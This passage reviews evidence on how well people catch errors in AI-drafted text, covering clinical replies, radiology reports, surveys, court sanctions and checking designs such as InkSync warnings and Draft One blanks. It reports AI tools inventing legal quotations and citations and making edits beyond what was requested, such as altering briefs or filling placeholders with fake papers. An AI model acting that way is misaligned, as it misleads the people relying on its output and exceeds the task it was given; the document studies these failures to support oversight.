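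The drafts saved little time in Groningen. Clinicians who kept a substantial part of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 for those who started with a blank reply. The clinicians who used the draft wrote faster but spent longer reading beforehand.

### Why an edit may not be a correction

Comparing the draft with the final message shows what changed, but not whether the draft was wrong. As with code, counting the changes can also mislead about how carefully someone checked, because a doctor may correct a wrong dose by changing one word, or miss it and change many words in the greeting.

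The examples in Tai-Seale and colleagues' paper seem to show physicians checking the drafts carefully. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an x-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept the friendly opening but wrote that, without a recent injury, an x-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. In another, the AI offered to prescribe a dose that the pharmacy had in stock, and the physician instead raised the risk of side effects. However, the researchers printed only three examples from more than 10,000 replies, and it takes a doctor to judge whether the drafts were wrong or just different from what these physicians preferred.

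At UC San Diego, replies that began with a draft included, by default, a sentence saying that the physician had reviewed and edited the message. The sentence was already in the draft, so a patient could have received it even if the physician had changed nothing.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need. They compared drafts from several models with replies that clinicians had written to the same messages, and counted what a clinician would have to add or delete to get the same content. They didn't observe anyone editing. The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have reduced the editing by about 26% compared with starting from nothing.

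The researchers also tried using one clinician's reply as the draft for another, which reduced the editing by only 24%. Clinicians differ so much in what they choose to tell a patient that even a colleague's reply would need about as much rewriting as the AI's. Heavy editing can therefore reflect a difference in judgement, so it doesn't show that clinicians are finding errors.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, states that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would writing replies themselves. The study didn't time anyone, and the team plans to measure editing time, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026). The Groningen timings suggest that the added time is modest. Clinicians who discarded most of a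 draft took a median of 171 seconds per reply, 14 seconds more than those who started with a blank reply.

Seegmiller and colleagues also found that clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special prompting or training did so in 2%. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and had persistent nausea. The AI suggested changes to her diet, but her physician asked whether she might be pregnant. A clinician reviewing the AI's draft sentence by sentence could approve all of it without thinking of that question.

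This would be an omission error, like missing the events that the automated aid didn't flag in Skitka's flight task. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI-drafted clinical notes, suggests that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reader has to notice that something is missing. But the review also cites evidence that people correct much of what they are given. In notes produced by speech recognition, human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

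Sorting clinicians' edits by subject gives a better idea of what they look for than counting changed words does. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes that AI had drafted from conversations between clinicians and patients. They grouped the clinicians' changes into 713 edits, some of which covered more than one subject.

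| Subject of the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Empathy and politeness | 3.1% |

These clinicians were clearly reading for medical content. In one of the paper's examples, a draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 milligrams. Many other edits added detail to statements that were vague but not wrong, such as changing "cramping" to "cramping at night".

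The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they signed a note without changing it. The researchers also compared the drafts with the final notes, not with what people had said in the consultation. An error the clinician missed would be in both versions, so it wouldn't appear in the data.

### Radiologists editing AI reports

Someone has to check the finished text against the facts to see which errors remain. In radiology, a second reader can do this by looking at the same scan. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) gave 20 chest CT scans to one qualified radiologist and two trainees. Each of them edited a draft that GPT-4 had written from the original report for half the scans, and a standard template for the other half. Half the GPT-4 drafts contained one to three planted errors, such as a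 false or missing finding. An experienced radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports.

| | Standard template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The drafts made reporting 24% faster, and the error rate didn't change significantly. But the averages correspond to only 11 errors with the template and eight with the drafts. If the errors were independent, counts this small are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to about 75% more.

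The paper gives no catch rate, but a rough estimate is possible. About 15 of the 30 drafts had planted errors, so there were at least that many to find, and no more than eight clinically significant errors of any kind remained. If all the planted errors were clinically significant, the readers removed about half of them or more.

Both groups were also editing pre-filled text. The standard template describes a healthy chest, and the radiologist changes whatever doesn't apply. A reader who overlooks fluid around the lungs will leave "No pleural effusion" in the report, with or without AI. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI drafts, correct or not. The highlighting may have helped readers catch false findings, but it couldn't draw their attention to missing ones.

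Radiologists in ordinary practice also worked faster with drafts. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied a hospital system in which radiologists could choose a template containing an AI draft. The researchers compared 11,980 x-ray reports made this way with the same number that the same radiologists had written earlier. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 seconds to 160.

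Before signing the drafts, the radiologists typically made changes amounting to 31% of the draft's length in words for chest x-rays and 63% for other x-rays. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports, half of them made with a draft, without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the earlier reports. These similar counts are limited evidence, because such corrections are so rare that even a rise from 16 to 24 wouldn't have been statistically significant. The corrections also include only errors that somebody noticed, as do the reverted pull requests at He and colleagues' software company. The radiologists chose when to use a draft, so they may have avoided the ones that looked wrong.

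Junior radiologists may write better reports with an AI draft. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, those who could revise an AI report averaged 4.36 for report quality, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. A senior radiologist reviewed and finalised all the reports before anyone used them for patient care.

These results look much better than those of the mammography experiment, in which radiologists mostly followed the wrong suggestions. But that experiment reported accuracy separately for right and wrong suggestions, while the main figures in the studies of drafts average over both. A draft can prevent errors as well as introduce them. Suppose radiologists working alone make ten errors in 100 reports. If AI drafts help them catch five findings they would have missed but also lead them to accept three false ones,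 the total falls to eight even though they failed to correct three of the AI's errors. Acosta and colleagues separately compared drafts containing planted errors with the template and found no significant difference in the final error rate, but they had only about 15 such reports.

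## Surveys and reported failures

Logs don't record why somebody skipped a check, so researchers also ask people directly. Court records also describe cases where a lawyer had to explain to a judge how an AI error got into a finished document. Both kinds of evidence leave out errors that nobody noticed.

### What people do with chat suggestions

The survey that Laban and colleagues published with InkSync had six multiple-choice questions. Of the 64 respondents, 39% were engineers, and the rest worked in business roles, sales or technical writing. About one in five had never used a chatbot for help with writing.

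About 51 of the 64 respondents used a chatbot. The 86% who worked its suggestions in by hand and the 17% who copied its version whole are presumably shares of that group, since 86% of all 64 would be 55 people, more than used a chatbot. The 17% would then be about nine people. Respondents could pick more than one answer, and 39% also said they sometimes asked the chatbot for further changes until the text suited them. The figures therefore count people rather than documents, and the same person might work through an important letter line by line and paste in a routine one whole.

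Laban and colleagues asked only about chatbots and didn't ask whether people found errors while working suggestions in by hand, so their survey can't show how much that step protects users.

About 60% of respondents said they checked new information with an outside tool, but this may overstate how often people check. Someone who checks once a month could truthfully give that answer, and some people may have picked it from the list because it is what a careful person would do.

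### Confidence in the AI

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people from many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three specific tasks instead of general habits, which produced 936 usable examples. For each task, people said whether they had thought critically, how confident they were in the AI and in themselves, and whether AI had changed how much effort six kinds of thinking took.

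People reported thinking critically in 555 of the examples (59%). Each additional point of confidence in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically. If someone with a confidence of 3 had a 60% chance of thinking critically, an otherwise similar person would have a 43% chance at 4 and a 27% chance at 5. The odds were instead about 30% higher for each additional point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task without AI, and 36% higher for each point of confidence in one's ability to evaluate the AI's output.

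As Lee and colleagues point out, these links don't establish a cause. People may think harder about difficult tasks and also trust the AI less with them. The researchers didn't check the AI's output, so some confident respondents may have been right not to check it. In the model of when checking is worthwhile, these respondents had a low p (the user's estimate of the chance of an error), but nobody knows whether it was too low.

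The obstacles to critical thinking that people described in their own words fit the other terms of the model as well.

| Obstacle | People who mentioned it (of 319) | Term in the model |
|---|---|---|
| They trusted or relied on the AI | 83 | Low p |
| They found the output hard to judge, for example because they didn't know the subject | 58 | Low d |
| The task seemed trivial | 55 | Low L |
| They had no time | 44 | High c |
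| They didn't see it as part of their job | 11 | Low L for them |

A sales representative with a daily quota wrote that they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Someone who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team. That can work if those colleagues know which text came from an AI and have time to check it.

### From writing to checking

Most respondents said AI made thinking easier. For five of the six kinds of thinking, such as recalling facts or putting ideas together, AI reduced the effort in 69% to 79% of examples and increased it in 4% or 5%. For evaluation, which includes checking quality, AI reduced the effort in 55% of examples and increased it in 16%.

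Lee and colleagues describe people shifting effort from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into their work, and from doing the task to supervising it, which the researchers call stewardship. One respondent, for example, checked whether the AI had added anything irrelevant or "changed up my main point of the letter".

In their written answers, 114 people (36%) mentioned comparing the AI's output with outside sources, such as official guidelines or a web search. This is well below the 60% in the InkSync survey, perhaps because these respondents had to think of the answer themselves.

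Less effort doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny. Lee and colleagues note that people may have done the same amount of thinking with the AI's help, or handed some of it to the AI. Some respondents also seem to have confused an easier task with easier critical thinking.

The shift towards fitting the AI's answer into one's work matters most for in-place editing, because the software does some of that fitting. If people do much of their reading while they fit the text in, they may read less when the software does it.

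The survey can't show whether people check AI output less when the tool edits in place. Of the respondents, 97% used ChatGPT, 19% used Copilot inside Microsoft products such as Word, and 15% used Gemini inside Google's products. Lee and colleagues didn't report results by tool, but they asked people to name the tool in each example. If enough people described both an embedded tool and a chatbot, they could compare how the same person behaved with each.

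Even that comparison could mislead, because people can't report errors they never noticed. Suppose the manager's AI tool makes ten errors in a year and the manager catches four. In a survey, the manager could report only those four. If in-place editing makes errors harder to notice, its users will remember fewer of them, and the worse interface will look more reliable. Experiments with known errors avoid this problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' test of a coding agent, most people who missed a silent error were confident in their code.

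### *Noland v. Land of the Free*

Court cases provide details that surveys lack, because a judge can compare the finished document with its sources. The California Court of Appeal's *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) is an unusually detailed example. A leasing agent lost an employment lawsuit, and her lawyer appealed. His opening brief contained 23 quotations from earlier cases, and 21 of them were fabricated.

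At the hearing, the lawyer said he had written the first drafts himself and then "enhanced" them with ChatGPT. He ran the results through other AI tools to look for errors and filed the briefs without reading the enhanced versions. He said he hadn't known that AI often invents legal sources, so he had not checked the quotations by hand.

Most of the cases he cited exist, but the quoted words do not appear in them. One quotation, about "frivolous litigation tactics", was attributed to a real case about a dispute with an estate agent over legal fees. The lawyer had to open the case and look for the words to find the error, because checking only that the case existed would not have revealed it.

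Because 21 of the 23 quotations were false, he would have had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one fabrication by checking two at random. Belanger (2025) reports in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* that a lawyer in a different dispute argued that typing a citation into a legal database takes 7.6 seconds. At that rate, looking up all 23 would take about three minutes, although finding the quoted words would take longer. Even so, a lawyer who thinks that AI doesn't invent quotations sees no reason to check them.

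The other AI tools did not replace that check. The lawyer listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok among the sources of the fabrications. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon wrote that the tools amplified one another's fabrications, though the court did not trace each quotation to a particular tool.

The California Court of Appeal held that the appeal was frivolous and broke the court's rules. It refused to let the lawyer file corrected briefs, ordered him to pay $10,000 to the court and sent the opinion to the State Bar. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI, but said that no court paper should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified".

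The court awarded nothing to the opposing lawyers, who had not alerted it to the fabrications and apparently learned of them only from its order. These lawyers had not written the brief and had every reason to look for weaknesses in it. The invented quotations were evidently hard to spot without opening the cases.

The case shows what can happen when people have AI rewrite their own text and assume they still know what it says. The lawyer used a chatbot, so the case doesn't show that in-place editing would have been worse. He also acknowledged relying on AI "to support citation of legal issues", so he didn't use it only for style. Suggested edits might have shown him new quotations in colour, but he would have had to look at them before accepting them all.

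### Edits that went beyond the request

Other lawyers asked for changes that sounded smaller. Belanger describes an Oklahoma lawyer who asked ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and didn't expect it to add citations.

In February 2026, the Connecticut Supreme Court ordered a lawyer in *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor* to answer questions about AI after the court received a list of corrections to a brief. Midwest Frontier AI's *The AI "Writing Help" Trap*, by a consultant who trains lawyers to use AI, quotes the reply. The lawyer had used Lexis, a legal database, for research, and ChatGPT to organise and format the brief and meet the word limit. According to the reply, "Counsel did not notice that AI had intuitively made changes to the brief". The lawyer found the errors later by comparing the quotations with their sources.

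This account comes from someone with a reason to make the mistake sound innocent. It is plausible, though, because tests show that current models sometimes change things they should leave alone. Shortening a brief also requires changing its wording, so a writer has no particular reason to suspect a shorter sentence, even though even a small improvement to quoted text is an error.

Midwest Frontier AI also describes *Kohls v. Ellison*, a federal case in Minnesota. An expert witness had left placeholders in a draft as reminders to add citations. ChatGPT filled them with invented academic papers, and the witness thought it had probably treated the placeholders as instructions. The witness pasted the edited text back into a word processor, and the opposing side discovered the fake citations.

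Here the edit also removed a safeguard, because the placeholder marked unfinished work and the complete citation that replaced it looked as if somebody had already done that work. A diff would have shown the replacement, but the finished page did not. The same thing could happen in the manager's letter if an AI tool replaced "check figure" with "41%", whether in a chat window or directly in Word.

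### A tool inside Word

Belanger also describes *United States v. McGee*, an Alabama case involving an embedded tool. A court-appointed defence lawyer asked to postpone a trial, and his request cited cases that did not exist. He had used Ghostwriter Legal, a plug-in for Microsoft Word. In October 2025, the judge fined him $5,000.

The lawyer said he chose the plug-in because "it appeared automatically in the sidebar of Word". The state bar provided a research service called Fastcase, but using it required opening a browser, and he found it tedious to switch between programs with a laptop's touchpad. He was also in a hurry and at a hospital caring for a relative after surgery.

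The lawyer knew that ChatGPT could invent cases but believed that Ghostwriter Legal was a "reliable research program", according to a summary of the order by the law firm Ropes & Gray. The judge noted that the product's own information listed ChatGPT as its default model. The lawyer told Belanger that the court had made "plainly erroneous findings of fact" and that the sanctions were on appeal.

If his explanation is accurate, the plug-in's position influenced which tool he used, which is different from making him read its output less closely. It made AI research easier to reach, but not the legal database. In the model, the effort of checking, c, stayed the same while the effort of producing text fell. Someone who uses a chatbot in a browser only has to open another tab to search for a case.

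However, the case is weak evidence about suggested edits or direct rewriting. The lawyer used the plug-in for research from a sidebar, which is closer to using a chat panel inside Word. A lawyer in that much of a hurry might also have failed to check text pasted from a website.

In another filing, the *Iovino Response to Show Cause Order*, lawyers attributed a colleague's mistakes to his reliance on AI in paid legal research services, including a Word "add-in". They described the interface in even less detail and blamed several tools together, so the add-in's part in the errors is unclear.

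### Counting reported failures

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of court cases involving material made up by AI. It held 712 cases when Ochsner wrote about it in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, many of them brought by people without a lawyer. Dividing the cases by type of tool wouldn't show which type makes people less careful, because nobody knows how many court papers people prepared with each.

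The number of reported failures is roughly

N × m × s

where N is the number of documents prepared with a tool, m is the share in which the user missed an error and s is the share of those that somebody else discovers and reports. The figures below are invented.

| | Chatbot | Tool inside Word |
|---|---|---|
| Documents (N) | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| User missed an error (m) | 2% | 4% |
| Somebody reported it (s) | 10% | 10% |
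| Reported failures | 200 | 40 |

Chatbot use leads to five times as many reports, although users of the Word tool miss errors in twice as large a share of their documents. A rise in reports over time is just as hard to interpret, since more people may be using AI or more judges may be looking for its mistakes.

The share of errors that get reported also depends on the type of error. Anyone with access to a legal database can show that a case doesn't exist, and opposing lawyers have a reason to look. A wrong waiting time in a letter to a hospital board could go unnoticed for years, because few readers would check the clinic's records. Court cases therefore reveal many invented citations but probably reveal few swapped digits or dropped conditions.

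Lawyers' explanations are not always reliable either. Belanger reviewed 23 cases and found that admitting to AI use early often reduced the penalty, but some lawyers still gave accounts that judges didn't believe. A New York lawyer said he had used Microsoft Copilot, then blamed malware for the false citations, then returned to his first explanation. A Louisiana lawyer blamed an AI feature of the Westlaw database, but the citations had come from a suspended lawyer whose tool remains unknown. Even if researchers knew how many documents people made with each tool, they would still have to establish which tool produced each error.

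## Designs meant to make users check

Most of the lawyers sanctioned over invented citations had never looked up the cases they cited. Software can try to prompt this check, for example by marking a doubtful claim or making the user wait before accepting it. Researchers have counted how many errors users missed with a few of these designs. Police departments already use other designs of this kind, in a product that until recently kept no copy of its drafts.

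### Warnings and suggested searches

The second InkSync experiment tested whether an editor could help people keep false information out of an email. Laban and colleagues had 35 people customise travel emails again, this time for trips to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia, places they expected participants to know less about. All the AI's suggestions came from the chat that places edits in the document. For about half of the requests, the researchers secretly instructed GPT-4 to include subtle factual errors.

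For the first email, participants had the chat but no help with checking its suggestions. For the second, if GPT-4 had labelled an edit as adding information, InkSync showed a warning that the edit contained "new unverified information". A Verify button produced a list of searches that each opened in Google with one click.

| Average per email | No support | Warning and searches |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate edits suggested | 2.5 | 3.1 |
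| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Checks started | 0 | 2.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Catch rate | 23.4% | 43.5% |

The catch rate nearly doubled, a statistically significant difference. The paper's introduction states that verification reduced the number of inaccurate edits people accepted by 44%, but that number fell from 2.3 to 1.7, or about 26%. The 44% seems to be the catch rate with support. Even with the warnings, people accepted more than half of the false edits.

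Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Participants seem to have edited first without support and then with it, since the paper numbers the tasks in that order and doesn't mention varying it. By the second email, they had already spent five minutes with an assistant that repeatedly produced made-up information. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment also caught more silent errors in their second round, after seeing their earlier results, though they had no new tool. Giving half the InkSync participants the support first would have separated the effect of practice from that of the design.

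The experiment also can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the searches. The results don't include how many accurate edits people dismissed, so some of the gain could come from people rejecting more edits, accurate or not.

A check took 44 seconds on average, so the 2.1 checks per email would take about a minute and a half of a five-minute task. The support prevented roughly 0.6 extra errors per email, which works out to about two and a half minutes of checking for each extra error prevented. These estimates are rough because most of the 500 or so checks behind the average must have come from a later task, in which people audited finished emails.

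### Auditing the AI's text afterwards

In the audit, participants had five minutes to check an email that somebody had edited in an earlier task. InkSync highlighted the AI's text in yellow if it added information and in grey if it didn't. Participants had to mark each passage as verified, incorrect or "not sure", and could use the same suggested searches.

When emails went through both supported editing and an audit, people prevented or detected 73% of the inaccurate edits. The editing stage stopped about 43.5%, so the auditors must have found roughly half of the rest. Detecting an edit meant marking the passage as incorrect, so somebody would still have to correct it.

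The auditors only had to check, whereas the editors were also trying to improve the email. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that people monitor automation less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. But the auditors had also just used the assistant and had reason to distrust it. A colleague who receives a highlighted letter at work might be less suspicious.

Everyone in this experiment had edits placed in the document, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors with a chat panel. But the audit depends on in-place editing. InkSync can track the AI's text character by character through later revisions because it inserted that text itself. When the manager pastes a paragraph from a chatbot in another tab, an ordinary word processor doesn't record which words the model wrote. In-place editing could therefore make errors easier to find later,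 if the product keeps this record and somebody uses it.

### Highlighting what is likely to be wrong

A warning on every new claim leaves the user to work out which claims are false. Highlighting only the doubtful words would narrow the search, but the software needs a way to choose them. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two such methods with 30 programmers at a large technology company.

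Programmers had up to ten minutes to fix each of three short pieces of Python code that OpenAI's Codex had written with errors. One version highlighted tokens that Codex had generated with a probability below about 0.69. Another highlighted tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when fixing the same code. Both versions highlighted about 200 characters across the three tasks.

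| Average per task | No highlights | Low model probability | Likely human edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Share of tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights, out of 7 | n/a | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlights based on the model's probabilities brought no measurable benefit. People worked significantly faster with highlights that marked likely edits, based on human edits, than with the probability highlights. They also passed more tests, but that difference could be due to chance. The results are harder to interpret because many attempts ran out of time, 70% without highlights and 44% with likely edits highlighted.

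A low probability often means only that the model had several good options. When it names a new variable, for example, many names would work, so each has a low probability without being wrong. The model can also give a false statement a high probability. In the hospital letter, this method might highlight "fell" because "dropped" would have worked just as well, and leave "41%" unmarked.

Programmers changed 65% of the likely-edit tokens when they were highlighted, compared with about 47% of the same tokens without highlights. For the low-probability tokens, the figures were 26% and 23%, so programmers weren't simply changing whatever was highlighted.

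The highlights also don't seem to have drawn attention away from the rest of the code, as AI prompts apparently did for the breast-screening readers Sánchez described. When likely edits were highlighted, people left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared this with 79% of all tokens in the version without highlights, but that figure includes the code that most needed fixing. Excluding that code, a rough calculation gives about 87% for that version too.

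In one task, deleting a highlighted "0" made the tests pass but left an unusual case wrong. Three of nine people with that highlight made this mistake, as did two of eleven without highlights. These numbers are too small to show whether the highlight made people more likely to stop checking.

The better method isn't ready for a product, because six people had to fix the code before the software could highlight it for anyone else. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose training a model on records of many users' edits to AI code. But those records would reflect what users notice, so if people usually keep a plausible wrong figure, the model won't highlight it.

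### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing interrupts quick decisions so that people have to think about a suggestion before following it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants. For each picture of a meal, participants had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions and was wrong in a quarter of the cases.

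The simpler designs showed the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence level when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs hid the suggestion until the person asked for it, required an answer before showing it, or made people wait 30 seconds. The researchers first analysed the forcing designs as a group, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences among them.

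| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "The system was complex", out of 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently", out of 5 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the suggestion was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw it immediately and about 67% with forcing. If that difference is real, forcing also made people reject some good advice. With a model that is wrong one time in twenty, the same gains on wrong suggestions and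 losses on right ones would make people less accurate overall.

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex, but the drops in trust and in willingness to use the system could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer could therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

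Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, both people who enjoy it and people who don't chose the right ingredient to remove much more often with forcing. But only those who enjoy such thinking did significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

### Forcing people to think in an editor

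Nobody in that experiment edited a document, but each forcing design has a counterpart in an editor. Autocomplete could wait for a keypress before it shows anything, or appear only after the writer has finished a sentence. Most current autocomplete instead appears during the pauses in which writers plan what to say. A chat panel resembles the design that hides suggestions until people ask for them, because the user has to type a request first. That could give chat-and-copy a small advantage, though an agent that edits the file also waits for a request.

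More recent experiments in editors leave the question open. The Word comments that Lou and colleagues tested in 2025 worked somewhat like cognitive forcing, because students had to make every change themselves, but the study didn't count missed errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' 2026 experiment, participants missed most of the silent errors even though the instructions had warned them about the limits of the automatic checks. In the essay experiments, general warnings about biased suggestions also failed to prevent the shift in attitudes. A prompt may work better if it gives people something specific to do, as InkSync's searches did, but no experiment here has compared such prompts with general warnings.

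### Blanks and deliberate errors in police reports

Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells Draft One, a program that writes police reports using the audio from an officer's body camera. According to an investigation by the digital rights group EFF (2025), it uses a version of ChatGPT and doesn't analyse the video. The officer edits the draft in Draft One's own window and can then paste it into the department's records system, so the product combines a pre-filled draft with copying.

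The draft contains blanks for details that the officer must supply. In the hospital letter, a similar blank might read "Waiting times fell by [insert figure]", and the manager would have to find the number. Axon states that officers must fill in the blanks before they can copy or submit the text. EFF reports that officers can quickly delete them instead. Both could be true if the software checks only that the brackets are gone.

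A blank stops the AI from inventing the missing fact, and it stays visible until someone deals with it. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, ChatGPT removed that safeguard by filling the expert witness's placeholders with citations to invented papers. But a blank prevents errors only in the detail it replaces, and an officer can fill in every blank without reading the sentences between them.

Departments can also choose to have Draft One insert silly sentences that an officer should notice and remove when reading the draft. ACLU (2024), a report by a civil liberties organisation, describes this option and quotes Axon's chief executive on "not-great feedback" from agencies.

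A silly sentence can show that someone has looked at that part of the text, but not that they have checked the facts around it. A manager who deletes a line about a giraffe in the waiting room could still send the board the "41%" figure without checking it. An obvious error might make people more careful about the rest of the draft, but in the coding experiment any such effect seemed to fade after one correct solution. Silly sentences could be more useful for measurement. A department that recorded how often officers removed them could estimate how many drafts had gone through unread.

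An Axon representative told Police Magazine that the company wanted enough "friction points" for officers to take the steps seriously. EFF found that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. Departments can also turn off some features. According to Marketplace's *Police departments are quietly disabling safeguards for AI-generated reports* (2025), documents obtained by a journalist showed that agencies had switched off tools that identify AI-written reports.

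EFF didn't measure how well the blanks or the silly sentences work. When EFF looked at Draft One in 2025, the software didn't keep the original draft, and its logs recorded only when an officer requested a draft, signed the disclosure or changed a setting. An Axon product manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Without the original draft, a department couldn't see what the officer had corrected. EFF opposes police use of these tools, but it based its account on Axon's manuals and on records from police departments.

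### What California's law requires

Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, now requires California agencies to keep some of the missing evidence. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reports the signing and the use of Draft One by Fresno's police.

The law, now section 13663 of the California Penal Code, requires a report written wholly or partly with AI to name the program and prominently disclose that AI was used. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any footage the program worked from.

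The signature could make officers check more carefully, because it makes them personally responsible for mistakes. In the model of when checking is worthwhile, this raises L, the harm to the user from missing an error. But signing can also become routine, and then a signature is no better evidence of checking than the review statement that UC San Diego's AI-assisted replies included by default.

Keeping the first draft lets an auditor measure what share of the AI's errors officers catch, though it doesn't make anyone read the draft. The auditor could compare the draft with the footage to find the errors, then check the final report to see which ones the officer corrected. The law doesn't require a log of each edit or of the time an officer spent reading, so the auditor couldn't tell a quick correction from a careful review. Outside researchers may struggle to make this comparison because,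 according to EFF, California exempts police reports from public disclosure.

Before the bill passed, EFF argued that Draft One couldn't comply with it because the program discarded its drafts. But according to a California Legislature analysis, the bill's author thought the product already offered what the law would require. California departments that use Draft One now need a setup that keeps the drafts.

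### What the model can do

A model can also make its own edits easier to check. InkSync instructs GPT-4 to suggest only changes related to the user's latest request, to prefer small edits and to label any edit that adds information. Laban and colleagues tested the labels separately by labelling 200 edits themselves without seeing GPT-4's labels. They agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of the edits, and the five disagreements were borderline cases. Evidence for the other behaviours comes from elsewhere or doesn't exist yet.

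| Behaviour | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the request | Asking code models to preserve the original reduced unnecessary changes by about a third | Small models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct grammar |
| Label new claims | GPT-4's labels were accurate, and InkSync's tested warnings relied on them | A change made by mistake may get no label |
| List every change | A proposal, with no test of its effect on catch rates | The list may leave out an accidental change |
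| Leave a blank for a missing fact | In use in Draft One, but with no published catch rate here | The user may delete the blank or guess |

The labels identify new information but don't show whether it is true. In the experiment, most of the errors were new claims that GPT-4 was instructed to invent, so it could be expected to label them as new. If a model accidentally changes "14%" to "41%" while making a paragraph more formal, it may label the edit as a rewording, in which case the manager will see no warning.

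A list of changes written by the model has the same weakness. The lawyer in *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor* needed to know about changes he hadn't asked for, and a model that made them by mistake might not have listed them. A diff is more reliable because software produces it by comparing the two versions, but it doesn't distinguish minor changes from important ones. A new comma appears in the same colour as a new figure.

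An editor could combine the two by having ordinary software list every changed number, date, name and quotation, and having the model explain each one. The swapped percentage would then appear in the list whether or not the model reported changing it. The invented quotations in *Noland v. Land of the Free* would also appear, if AI had added them through such an editor. This is only a proposal, and it would miss other errors, such as WorkBuddy dropping a payment condition from a contract or the omission of a question that a doctor should have asked.

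### When warnings become routine

The tests of these designs were short. InkSync users had the warnings for one five-minute email, and the programmers saw each kind of highlight for at most ten minutes. People who see the same warning every day may stop noticing it, an effect called habituation. Within a single task, one programmer ignored the highlights based on model probability because there were so many that "it was noise". Testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents also refused a much smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session.

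Users may also have good reason to ignore warnings that are seldom useful. Suppose a check takes 44 seconds and always finds the error. About half of the edits in the InkSync experiment were wrong, so someone who checked them at random would find an error about every minute and a half. If only one flagged edit in 50 were wrong, finding one would take about 37 minutes. If a missed error wastes ten minutes, checking saves time only if more than about 7% of the flagged edits are wrong. Better models could therefore make this kind of warning less worth following.

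Showing fewer warnings would help only if the software could identify which claims were likely to be false. GPT-4 was poor at this in the first InkSync experiment, where the researchers confirmed only about one in five of the errors it listed. Today's models are probably better at it. A simpler option is to base warnings on how serious a mistake would be, so that the software warns about a changed dose or a figure for the hospital board but not about a restaurant recommendation.

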